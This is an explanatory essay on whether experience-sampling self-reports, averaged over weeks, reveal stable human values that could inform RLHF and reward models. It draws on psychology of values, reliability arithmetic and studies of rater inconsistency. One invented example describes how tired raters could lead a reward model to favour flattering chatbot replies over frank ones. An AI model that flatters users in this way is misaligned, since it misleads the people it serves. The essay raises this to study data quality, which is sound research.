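# What repeated short self-reports can and cannot reveal about stable human values for AI training

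## What short repeated self-reports are and why AI training might use them

Experience sampling is a research method in which people answer the same few short questions several times a day during their ordinary lives. Health researchers often call it ecological momentary assessment. Psychologists have used it for decades, mostly to track mood, pain, stress and everyday behaviour, and only rarely to study values. Developers usually collect each human judgement about an AI system once, but some AI researchers now want to collect these judgements repeatedly over weeks, in a similar way. Whether that would help depends on what a quick answer reveals about the person who gives it, and whether what it reveals stays true over time.

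Marta, an invented participant, runs a repair shop. Three times a day, a short form on her phone asks what she has been doing for the past fifteen minutes and how important it was to her, while doing it, to be honest, to decide for herself, and to help someone. She rates each from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). On Tuesday morning she has just told a customer that his repair will cost more than he hoped, and she rates honesty 4. That evening she has been cooking for her father, so she rates helping 4 and honesty 1. After a month she has filled in about ninety forms. Her questions are adapted from *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, in which Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked Polish participants about nine values, seven times a day for a week.

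### How experience sampling works

*Intensive Longitudinal Data Collection Methods in Health Research* (Courtney and Dunton, 2026) describes three basic ways to time the prompts. Random prompts suit unpredictable experiences, such as stress, and make it hard for participants to adjust their mood or behaviour in advance. Fixed prompts suit things that happen at the same hour every day. Event-triggered prompts come when a particular event happens, such as a drink or exercise. Mixed schedules are fairly common. Marta, for example, gets one prompt at a random moment each morning, afternoon and evening.

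The prompt schedule determines which moments of Marta's life are recorded. Random prompts will mostly reach her in the shop or the kitchen, when little is at stake. Prompts sent after every argument would reach her under strain, and the two records could look as if they came from different people.

Three prompts a day is a light load. Most studies send six a day for seven days, according to *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research*, which summarizes the 477 articles that Wrzus and Neubauer (2022) pooled in *Ecological momentary assessment*. *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data* reports a median of four a day for ten days among children and adolescents, and finds that studies with more prompts a day tend to run for fewer days (a correlation of −0.40). Researchers can cover a longer period by prompting in bursts. Courtney and Dunton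 describe a study that prompted participants once every waking hour for four days, then returned for another four days in a later burst. This design is appealing for questions about values because a single week of answers, however dense, is weak evidence of anything lasting.

The method exists largely to reduce memory errors. Suppose Marta were asked only once, at the end of the month, how much honesty had mattered to her. She would rely on whatever came to mind most easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and she would recall personally charged episodes more readily than dull ones. She would give too much weight to a shouting match over a bill, because it was the most intense moment (the peak effect), and to whatever happened just before she answered (the end effect). If the question covers only the past fifteen minutes, she has little to reconstruct. Courtney and Dunton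 advise matching the length of this window to the subject. People can say fairly reliably whether they spent time with their child in the past four hours, but their memory of how strong a feeling was fades much faster. Remembering how much honesty mattered during a conversation seems more like remembering the strength of a feeling.

A short window doesn't prevent participants from changing how they read the questions or use the scale during a study. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, 2026) describes a "generally unspoken belief" among researchers that both stay the same from the first prompt to the last. If Marta's 4 in the third week means what her 3 meant in the first, her record will show a rise that never took place. Ready-made questions about values are also scarce. *The effects of values-based digital microinterventions on mental health and valued living* describes a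 planned trial whose team wrote its own questions, including one on how easily participants could identify, at that moment, the values that drive their lives.

### How a quick rating becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. All the leading laboratories use it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). It is useful because most people can pick the more helpful of two replies, even though nobody can write down a formula for "helpful". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the technique to work from 2017 in which people compared short clips of behaviour from Atari games and simulated robots.

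*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes three steps for training language models. First, developers fine-tune a model on example prompts and replies. Raters then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores replies. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version they started with.

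In the middle step a tap on a screen turns into a number. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, converts the gap between them into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices.

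That formula doesn't account for when the rater answered or in what condition. If the same rater gives opposite answers a month apart, it treats the difference as noise around one fixed preference, so a quick rating is taken as a measure of something lasting. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how this assumption could fail. Suppose Marta rates chatbot replies for extra money, and picks the frank reply over the flattering one 80% of the time when rested and 40% of the time when exhausted. If she does half her rating in each condition, the reward model will estimate 60%, which is wrong for both. If she does nine-tenths of it exhausted, the estimate will be 44%, which favors the flattering reply. More ratings under the same conditions would only make the 44% more precise. These numbers are invented, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis to test, since most public evidence of strain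 concerns workers who screen harmful content rather than workers who rank replies.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question developers' assumptions that the rater has a preference about the reply, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters recovers the true signal. They accept that these assumptions probably hold well enough when one reply is plainly better, but worry about harm, political neutrality and emotional support, where a rater may have no settled view to report. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies the criticism to direct preference optimisation, a related technique that has no separate reward model but still relies on preferences staying stable.

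One remedy is to ask people repeatedly, including after they have acted on a chatbot's advice, as Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. Researchers can also gather repeated evidence without a questionnaire. For *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 participants talked with a chatbot called Day for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each, and the researchers looked for values in these everyday conversations.

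Marta's ninety forms are another kind of data, because none of them mentions a chatbot's reply. A developer who wanted to use them would have to predict from "honesty matters to Marta" that she would want the blunt answer in a particular case, and that prediction could be wrong.

### Preferences, values and what lies between them

Much of the alignment literature skips this step by treating preferences and values as the same thing. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Two readers checked each one against a list of questions. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, and 79% neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated values as measurable.

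The readers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper dealt with preferences or principles, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as static or changing, so the finding that 53% treated them as static deserves little weight. All four starting papers also belong to the line of work that trains models on human feedback, and papers citing them are likely to discuss preferences. The 82% therefore describes that tradition up to 2024 better than it describes alignment research as a whole. Some researchers in that tradition did distinguish preferences from values. Smart and colleagues quote Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that they had aligned their model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

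A single tap can reflect at least four things. Mood is how Marta feels at that moment, such as irritable because the bus was late. Satisfaction is how well something met her wants. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as two chatbot replies. A value is a broad goal or standard, such as honesty, that she treats as important across situations. A preference may or may not express a value. If Marta picks the shorter reply because she is tired, her choice has nothing to do with honesty, even if the shorter reply is the honest one.

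The model of values that psychologists use most comes from Shalom Schwartz. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals. These beliefs are linked to emotion, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies and each other. Values apply across situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern a particular action or object. People also rank their values, and the relative importance of the competing values guides each decision.

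Schwartz names ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Openness to change is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (concern for others). *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, a later paper by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, divides the circle into 19 values. In Marta's case, freedom is self-direction, helping her father is benevolence, and helping a stranger is universalism. Honesty is not a separate value; its closest match is probably the part of benevolence that concerns being reliable and trustworthy.

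Schwartz also holds that values influence everyday decisions in ways that are "rarely conscious", and that people become aware of them when an action sets one cherished value against another. This is a difficulty for experience sampling because most of Marta's prompts arrive when her values aren't in conflict. On Schwartz's account, she may notice little about her values at those moments, even if she taps a number.

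Values are supposed to hold across situations, yet a person's rating of one can drop from 4 to 1 between morning and evening. Skimina and colleagues explain this by distinguishing value traits from value states. A value trait is how important a value is to a person in general. A value state is how important it is to her during a particular activity, and it depends on both the trait and the situation. Someone who cares a great deal about helping others does not spend all day helping, but she responds more quickly when someone needs it. Not everyone accepts the idea of a general value trait. Smart and colleagues point to anthropological work in which values get their meaning from particular situations and cultures. On that view, a person's values would be less general than the idea of a trait implies.

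### Three meanings of "stable"

Researchers who call a value stable may mean that its average level stays the same, as when Marta's honesty ratings average 3.2 in both spring and autumn. They may mean that people keep their places relative to one another, as when Marta rates honesty higher than her brother does both times. Or they may mean that one person keeps the same order of priorities, such as honesty first, then helping others, then freedom.

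One of these can easily change while another stays the same. If everyone in a study grows bored and every average falls by half a point, the levels change, but Marta still rates honesty higher than her brother does and still puts it first among her own values. If her average for honesty falls from 3.4 to 3.0 while his rises from 3.0 to 3.4, they swap places but their joint average stays the same. Or her honesty rating may stay at 3.2, well above his, while her rating for helping others rises from 2.9 to 3.5. Her honesty rating alone would show no change, but she might now choose differently between a true answer and a kind one.

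The order of a person's priorities probably matters most for AI training, because chatbot replies so often involve trade-offs between them. Skimina and colleagues get closer to measuring that order by subtracting each participant's overall average from her individual ratings, which also reduces the influence of people who rate nearly everything 4.

### Four views of what the answers reveal

Researchers disagree about what a record like Marta's could show. Some think each answer is a noisy measure of a stable value, which can be estimated by averaging enough answers. Others think people often have no settled answer and form one when prompted, based on whatever is on their minds. A third group thinks reports made in the moment are more accurate than reports from memory, which give too much weight to the most intense moments and the final ones. Still others think values show in what a person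 would endorse after reflection, with more time and information than Marta has between two customers.

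## The view that many short answers average out to a stable value

Psychologists who trust averages accept that a person's answers vary widely. They expect Marta to rate honesty 4 in the shop and 1 in the kitchen. But they think each person's answers vary around a stable average, which differs from person to person, and that a researcher can find it by collecting enough answers.

The view grew out of a long argument over whether personality traits exist. In 1968 Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared people's behaviour in different situations, and found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. (A correlation of 1 would mean that people ranked in exactly the same order in both situations, and 0 that their rank in one didn't help predict their rank in the other.) As *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) illustrates, correlations this low mean that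 the most talkative guests at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative people in a seminar. Many psychologists concluded that traits don't exist. Seymour Epstein responded in *The stability of behavior* (1979) by averaging over many occasions instead of comparing single ones. For several kinds of response, the more occasions he averaged, the more reliable the measurement became.

Average moods are also more stable than single mood reports. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) gave 42 students at the University of Illinois wristwatches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. At each alarm the students rated how they felt at that moment, completing 3,512 forms in total. Their average positive mood in the first three weeks correlated at 0.79 with their average in the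 last three, and their average negative mood at 0.81. For a single report from each half, Diener and Larsen estimated correlations of only 0.48 for positive mood and 0.39 for negative mood. The difference was larger for physical activity, with a correlation of 0.58 for averages and 0.08 for single reports.

Behaviour varies at least as much as mood. In the three studies behind Fleeson (2001), *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality*, people reported on their current behaviour in everyday life for two to three weeks. In a typical study of this kind, participants rate how extraverted, agreeable or conscientious they are being, on a scale from 1 to 7, several times a day. The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, and varied more between occasions than people's averages varied from person to person. Yet averages from different weeks typically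 correlated at around 0.9, which Fleeson calls "among the highest correlations in psychology". He concludes that a trait is best thought of as a distribution, with a wide range of behaviour around a very stable centre. On this account, Marta's 4 and her 1 don't contradict each other, because both come from the same distribution.

The argument carries over naturally to values. If a value is a goal that matters to someone across situations, then averaging that person's answers across situations looks like a direct way to measure it. Skimina and colleagues liken value traits to personality traits, which become visible in behaviour added up over time and occasions.

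### The arithmetic of averaging

The idea can be written as a simple sum:

answer = group mean + lasting personal level + passing state + error

Suppose the people in Marta's study rate honesty 2.6 on average, and her own lasting level is 0.6 higher, at 3.2. On Tuesday morning, the conversation about the repair bill adds 0.7 and a slightly careless tap adds 0.1, so she answers 4.0. In the evening, at the stove, her passing state subtracts 2.0 and error subtracts another 0.2, so she answers 1.0. Across many forms, these deviations should cancel, leaving an average close to 3.2.

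Honesty really did matter less to Marta while she was chopping onions, so her answer was accurate. But if the form has only one question about honesty, a researcher can't tell a passing state like hers from an accidental tap, and averaging removes both.

How many answers it takes depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in repeated answers that comes from lasting differences between people:

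intraclass correlation = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

If people's lasting levels have a variance of 0.25, and each person's answers vary around her own level with a variance of 0.75, the intraclass correlation is 0.25, the share of total variance that comes from differences between people. This is also the reliability of a single report, meaning the expected correlation between two randomly chosen answers from each person. Published figures for personality are often higher. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, differences between people accounted for 54% to 67% of the variation in trait-related experiences and 31% to 55% of the variation in behaviour.

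The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k reports:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

ICC stands for intraclass correlation. With an ICC of 0.25 and 20 reports, the formula gives a reliability of 5 / 5.75, or 0.87, for the average, even though each report is a weak measurement on its own.

That figure is correct only if Marta's departures from her usual level are independent from one report to the next. If she is still annoyed at three o'clock about something that happened at noon, her second form partly repeats her first. Suppose these departures correlate at 0.4 between neighbouring reports, and less between reports further apart. A common approximation multiplies the number of reports by (1 − 0.4) / (1 + 0.4), so 20 reports count as about 8.6 independent ones and the reliability falls to 0.74. The table shows how both figures grow with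 the number of reports.

| Reports averaged | Reliability if reports are independent | Reliability if neighbouring departures correlate at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Diener and Larsen used the formula in reverse to estimate how well single reports would have agreed. They first corrected their averages for unreliability, which raised the figure for positive mood from 0.79 to 0.95. They acknowledge that such a correction can make the results harder to interpret, since the reliability of people's responses is what is being studied. Without it, the single-report figure for positive mood would fall from 0.48 to below 0.2. Single answers may therefore be even weaker evidence than the published estimates suggest, which strengthens the case for averaging.

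Reliability in this sense concerns how people compare with each other. Ranking one person's own values is harder. Suppose Marta's long-run averages are 3.2 for honesty and 2.9 for helping, and her ratings of the two vary independently, each with the variance of 0.75 used above. After 20 forms, chance alone would typically shift the gap between her averages by about 0.27, which is nearly as large as the gap. After 90 forms, the typical shift falls to 0.13, and the order of her priorities is fairly certain. The carry-over between prompts raises that 90-form figure to about 0.2, which leaves the order somewhat in doubt.

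Predicting a single answer is harder still. With an ICC of 0.25, even someone who knew everyone's lasting level exactly could account for only a quarter of the variation in single answers. Diener and Larsen warn that high correlations between averages don't make personality any better at explaining individual responses. Fleeson agrees that traits are of little use for predicting what someone does at a given moment. So an average suits decisions that apply across many conversations, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with Marta by default, but it is a poor guide to what she wants from a particular reply.

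### What repeated answers about values have shown

Most of the direct evidence on values comes from one Polish research programme. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) introduced the distinction between value traits and value states in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, and tested it on 13,873 reports of everyday activities by 374 people, 79% of them women, with an average age of about 24. Prompts arrived at random times between 9:30 a.m. and 9:30 p.m., at least an hour apart, and expired after 45 minutes. Participants completed an average of 37 reports each. The mean of 37 independent reports would have a reliability of about 0.93 with an ICC of 0.25, and 0.80 with an ICC of only 0.10. A week of such reports should therefore be enough to rank people dependably on their average for that week.

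Skimina's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, reports that value states, like personality states, vary more within people than between them, which puts their intraclass correlation below 0.5. So far this fits the averaging view, which predicts a lot of variation within people and some lasting differences between them.

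A second result fits the view less well. The typical order of importance of value states differed substantially from that of value traits, as measured by questionnaire. If averaging only removed noise and left the trait, the two orders should have matched. Skimina and colleagues suggest that a value's importance at a given moment depends more on the situation than on the person's general ranking of values.

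Someone who trusts averages could reasonably reply that they might still rank people correctly on a given value. Ordinary weeks offer plenty of chances to enjoy oneself and few to help a stranger, so everyone's average for helping strangers will be low, but the people who care most about strangers could score higher on it than everyone else. However, the averages might get the order of each person's values wrong, and that order is what a developer would most want to know.

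The answers did carry information about values. When participants said they had chosen an activity freely, their ratings reproduced Schwartz's circle of compatible and conflicting values, which random tapping wouldn't do. The pattern didn't appear for activities imposed by other people or circumstances, which made up 31% of the reports. In their 2019 paper, Skimina and colleagues analysed only the chosen activities, assuming that the imposed ones don't reflect a person's true values. After dropping another 176 unusable reports, they had 9,416 from 369 people, an average of about 26 each, though at least one person had only one left. Anyone who averages Marta's ninety forms has to decide whether to include the hours she spent on her tax return.

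The same paper gives some evidence that combining reports helps with values too. In a separate study, 703 people reported how often in the past year they had done each of 209 everyday activities, from ironing to reading poetry, and filled in a questionnaire on 19 values. Most correlations between a value and a single activity were weak. When the researchers combined the ten activities most closely related to each value, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.45, with an average of 0.32. Part of that increase comes from choosing the ten activities for their high correlations in the same data.

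The longest study is the most relevant to a claim about stability. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, ran the one-week procedure three times, five to seven weeks apart, with partly overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 people. Each time, participants also filled in the values questionnaire. The researchers distinguished four structures, two for value traits and two for value states, and found all four stable over time.

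"Structure" here means the pattern of which values go together, and that pattern can stay the same while individuals change. If Marta gave her brother's first-wave ratings in the second wave, and he gave hers, the group's structure would not change. The finding suggests that the questions kept working in a similar way for several months, but it doesn't establish that Marta's average for honesty in March predicts her average in May. To test that, researchers would have to correlate each person's averages across waves. To test whether averaged states recover value traits, they would have to correlate those averages with the same person's questionnaire scores. These two correlations matter most to the averaging view, and neither is among the main findings of the 2018 and 2021 papers.

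Related fields do have such figures. In the study of older adults, participants' average trait-related experiences in one week correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with their averages in the next. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* (2025) followed students in bursts across three school years. Their averaged momentary emotions correlated with their questionnaire answers about the same emotions at between 0.39 for shame and 0.61 for boredom. Character strengths, which are positively valued traits, are closer to values. In *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, Wagner and Gander had 199 German-speaking participants keep a diary for two weeks. The averaged daily reports agreed well with participants' answers to a questionnaire on the same strengths.

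Two measures can rank people similarly and still give different average scores. *Assessing psychological variables on mobile devices* describes a study that asked students similarly worded questions about learning, once about their usual experience and repeatedly about the present moment. Their general answers were higher than the average of their momentary answers for enjoyment and for how much they valued the learning, but lower for how much control they felt. There is a separate dispute, about memory, over which kind of answer is more accurate.

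### How long an average stays true

A one-week study can't distinguish a person's lasting values from a temporary change that persists all week. If Marta's father is ill that week, helping him will matter more to her throughout, and the formula will include the increase in her lasting level. More prompts that week would only make the measurement of this raised level more precise.

Shryock, Condon and Weston (2025), in *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, tested how the number of observations per person affects the stability of average emotion ratings over a week and over a year. They used data from two experience sampling studies that had prompted people in separate bursts. They needed about 14 observations per person to reach a correlation of 0.50 between averages a year apart.

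Fourteen reports is encouragingly few, but 0.50 is a modest target, as Shryock and colleagues acknowledge. With an ICC of 0.25, the average of 14 independent reports should have a reliability of 0.82. If the two years differed only in passing states and error, their averages should correlate at about that level. The gap between 0.50 and 0.82 may exist because emotions have an ICC below 0.25, or because part of each person's "lasting" level lasted for the burst and then faded.

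To illustrate the second possibility with invented numbers, suppose 0.15 of the 0.25 reflects something that lasts a year and 0.10 reflects that particular week. Two 14-report averages taken a year apart would then correlate at 0.49, close to what Shryock and colleagues found. Even with unlimited reports in each week, the correlation could not exceed 0.60. Researchers could separate the two parts only by prompting people in other weeks, and even then a real change in someone's values over the years would look much like a fading mood.

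The spread of a person's answers is harder to estimate than the average, but it would be useful to know for values. Someone who rates honesty 3 everywhere differs from someone who rates it 4 at work and 2 at home, though both can have the same average. Fleeson found that some people consistently varied more than others, but his studies lasted only two to three weeks. Over a year, Shryock and colleagues needed about 42 observations per person for the spread to reach a correlation of 0.50, and for many emotions it did not reach that level even with all the available observations. Asking people how variable they are doesn't easily solve this problem, because their answers correlate only weakly with the variability calculated from their repeated reports, according to *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*.

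### Errors that survive averaging

Averaging cancels errors that go up as often as they go down, but not errors that always point the same way. If Marta likes to think of herself as honest and adds half a point each time, her average will be half a point too high whether she fills in 20 forms or 90. Since some people do this and others don't, the habit also makes people look more different from each other than they are. That raises the intraclass correlation, so the measure appears to improve. *Assessing Personality States* (Horstmann and Ziegler, 2020) breaks a momentary report into components much like those in the sum above and puts such habits in the lasting part, alongside real traits. Subtracting Marta's overall average from each rating, as Skimina and colleagues do, corrects for a habit of rating everything highly but not for a habit of flattering herself about honesty in particular.

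For moods, the problem seems small. Diener and Larsen had their students describe what they meant by a 2 or a 4, place their numbers along a line of emotion words, and complete a test of how much they wanted to make a good impression. Adjusting for all three lowered the three-week correlation only from 0.79 to 0.76 for positive mood and from 0.81 to 0.77 for negative mood. But students who were keener to make a good impression reported less negative mood (a correlation of −0.34). People probably feel more pressure to appear honest or helpful than to appear cheerful, so I would not assume that the mood result holds for values.

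A misread question does more damage. To capture power over resources, Skimina and colleagues asked how important it was to "gain some advantage for yourself". Participants linked this to eating and resting, and it accounted for nearly half of the strong links between sleeping and any value. They had apparently taken "advantage" to mean anything that did them good. They linked helping "someone you did not know" mostly to working, and its pattern across activities resembled that of doing what someone else expected (a correlation of 0.68). Averaging a thousand answers to either question would give a precise estimate of something other than the intended value. The usual checks may not catch this. Horstmann and Ziegler reviewed 24 studies of personality states and found that researchers most often averaged each person's reports and then tested whether the averaged items were consistent with each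 other. Questions can pass this test even when everyone misreads them in the same way.

An average also reflects the life a person happens to lead. About a fifth of the activities for which participants rated avoiding danger especially highly involved travelling by car, bus, tram, train or plane. A delivery driver would therefore tend to score higher on security than an office worker who cares about it just as much. Skimina found that people who value tradition more take part in religious practices more often, but found no such link for valuing care for those close to them. Yet caring matters more to people during religious practices than at other times, perhaps because they are praying for their families. Regular churchgoing could thus raise someone's average for caring even if she is not a more caring person in general.

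Researchers can deal with this by comparing people within the same kind of activity, but each comparison then uses fewer reports, and the results may differ between activities. Diener and Larsen had about 28 reports per student from work and another 28 from recreation. Average positive mood in the two settings correlated at 0.70. For feeling sociable the correlation was 0.01, so a student's overall average for sociability combined two essentially unrelated numbers.

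Life satisfaction was the clear exception. Its averages at work and in recreation correlated at 0.97, and even single reports three weeks apart would have correlated at an estimated 0.87. Diener and Larsen suggest that some judgements change little once people have formed them. Marta's answers to a general question about how much honesty matters in her life may well be similarly stable, in which case asking ninety times would add little to asking once. The finding that value states depend heavily on the situation suggests that her answers about the past fifteen minutes may be more like those about sociability. If so, the average of her ninety answers could change as soon as she hired someone else to deal with the customers.

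## The view that people make up their answers when asked

If hiring an assistant could change Marta's average for honesty, that average may never have measured anything lasting about her. Many political scientists and decision researchers would expect this, because they think people often make up an answer when asked. If Marta has no opinion on a subject but answers anyway, perhaps to be polite, her answer is a non-attitude. If she forms a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, it is a constructed preference.

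### Answers that looked like coin flips

The classic evidence comes from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), which used a study in which interviewers asked the same American voters the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 10 expected from coin flips. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would do so.

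A mixture of firm believers and guessers would produce that figure. If 30% of voters hold a fixed view and the other 70% flip a coin each time they are asked, 65%, or 13 in 20, will give the same answer twice (30% plus half of 70%).

Converse found that voters' answers four years apart correlated about as highly as answers two years apart. If voters had been gradually changing their minds, the changes would have added up and the four-year correlations should have been lower. For example, a correlation of 0.4 over each two-year gap would fall to 0.16 over four years if each change were independent of the last. Converse instead proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have perfectly stable opinions and everyone else answers at random. He tested it on the question he thought most likely to fit, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric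 power. The fit was almost perfect, and fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion. Other questions fitted somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had genuinely changed sides.

To answer the objection that the questions were bad, Converse looked at people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers on that subject were much more stable, nearly as stable as party loyalty, the steadiest thing he measured. So how well a question worked could depend on whether the person cared about the subject. Marta has to think about honesty with customers every week, so by that standard her answers about it deserve more trust than her answers about how a chatbot should discuss housing policy.

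Repeating a question a few times doesn't reliably expose guessers. A quarter of people who answer by flipping a coin will give the same answer three times in a row. In the 30/70 population above, more than a third of the people with three matching answers would be guessing. Ninety prompts would expose nearly all the guessers, except those with a habit such as always tapping 3.

### Preferences that depend on how one asks

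*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) draws instead on evidence that people often rank the same options differently when asked in two equivalent ways. If people simply looked up their preferences, both ways should produce the same ranking, which decision theorists call procedure invariance. Slovic asks in what sense a preference exists if the ranking depends on how the question is asked.

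Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, found that people's preferences between improvements in consumer goods and improvements in air quality depended on how they were asked. The results favoured the goods more when people stated how much they would pay for each improvement, and cleaner air more when people chose which of the two was more valuable to them.

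Suppose Marta says she would pay $150 for a better camera and $100 for cleaner air in her town. Asked a minute later which improvement is more valuable to her, she reverses herself and picks the air. Both answers make sense. Cameras are sold at a price and clean air isn't, so she gives more weight to what the camera offers when she answers in dollars. Psychologists call this a compatibility effect, in which features that match the form of the answer count for more. When she chooses directly, she thinks about which improvement matters more, and health seems more important than sharper photographs. This is a prominence effect, in which the most important feature counts for more in a choice than in a price.

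Asking again would not resolve the conflict. If Marta named prices every day for a month, the camera might rank first every time, and if she made choices every day, the air might. Either record would look stable. Similarly, one developer might have her rate honesty from 1 to 4 while another has her choose between a blunt reply and a kind one. The two could get conflicting rankings, each supported by a month of consistent data.

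People may not recognize a preference they have just expressed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to pick the better of two chatbot replies and explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked. The workers missed 91% of these swaps. One worker chose a reply that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

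This is weaker evidence against real preferences than it seems. The page showed only one reply, so people may have had a real preference but forgotten which unfamiliar text they preferred. Some people who missed a swap gave reasons that matched their original choice. But if people can't tell their choice from its opposite a moment later, a developer has little reason to expect that choice to hold for a month.

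### Answers drawn from what is on a person's mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people don't have opinions as specific as survey questions. In their account, people are internally conflicted about most political issues and answer with whatever ideas come to mind first, so their answers can change without any guessing or forgetting. Marta, for example, may believe both that people deserve the truth and that there is no need to hurt them. A customer disputing a bill brings the first thought to mind, and her father asking whether he looks old brings the second. Neither answer is an error, because she would stand by both thoughts, but she hasn't stated an opinion about honesty in general.

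The theory has had mixed success in experiments. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) analysed a 1989 pilot survey in which some questions were worded to draw attention to particular considerations. Changing this wording changed the pattern of support in two of the four issue areas. If answers depend on what people have in mind, supplying the same considerations each time should also make answers more stable, but Zaller found only modest support for this. People evidently came to the interview with many of the considerations they drew on.

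A developer could easily miss that this theory predicts stable results from repeated prompts. Suppose Marta has an 80% chance of thinking about people deserving the truth when a prompt reaches her among customers, and a 20% chance elsewhere. She rates honesty highly if that thought is on her mind and lower if it isn't. If 60 of her 90 prompts arrive among customers, she will give about 54 high ratings, and chance will typically shift that number by only about four. The two halves of her month will therefore give similar results, as will another month of the same work.

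Then she hires an assistant, and only 30 of the next 90 prompts reach her while she is with customers. She now gives about 36 high ratings. Her beliefs haven't changed, and in each setting the same thoughts come to mind as often as before. Her first average was steady because her job was steady, and it reflected the considerations that often came to mind at work.

The average still partly reflects Marta herself. Another shopkeeper might think about people deserving the truth at only half of such moments. If the gap between them persisted in every setting, it would be a lasting difference in what they tend to care about. If surroundings explained almost everything, such gaps would be small between people in similar situations. Diener and Larsen's students were consistent across settings in mood but not in sociability, which suggests that how much surroundings explain depends on the question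 asked.

### Four kinds of chatbot rating

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to RLHF. They sort ratings into four types and recommend a different treatment for each.

| Type of response | What the rater does | Typical sign | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | Very different ratings of the same item at different times | Exclude it or give it less weight |
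| Constructed preference | Builds a preference from whatever stands out | Different ratings of the same request in different words | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task or reads carelessly | Ratings that depend on presentation order, or high marks for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, which may be unsettled | Similar answers across times and wordings | Use it for training |

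Only the test for non-attitudes needs items repeated across sessions. When raters choose between two replies, it measures how often they make the same choice again, with 50% suggesting guesswork. When they rate replies out of 100, it can count two scores as the same if they are within, say, 15 points. The framing test needs two wordings of the same request, and the order test needs replies in varying order. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest comparing a rater's answers to several items about the same value. Developers could run the other three tests in a single session. They could rarely run the test for non-attitudes on existing data, because the most widely used RLHF datasets seldom include a second rating of the same reply by the same person.

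These consistency tests do not detect a rater who always understands a word differently from everyone else, which is a common problem. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Nearly half wanted truthfulness, but some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. A person could ask for truthfulness many times without a developer learning which of these she meant.

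#### What the PRISM ratings showed

Those 1,500 people were taking part in PRISM, a project in which they also rated chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of ratings in which one person had rated very similar material twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. But in more than half of those 136 pairs, the replies were not identical, so the different scores may have been fair.

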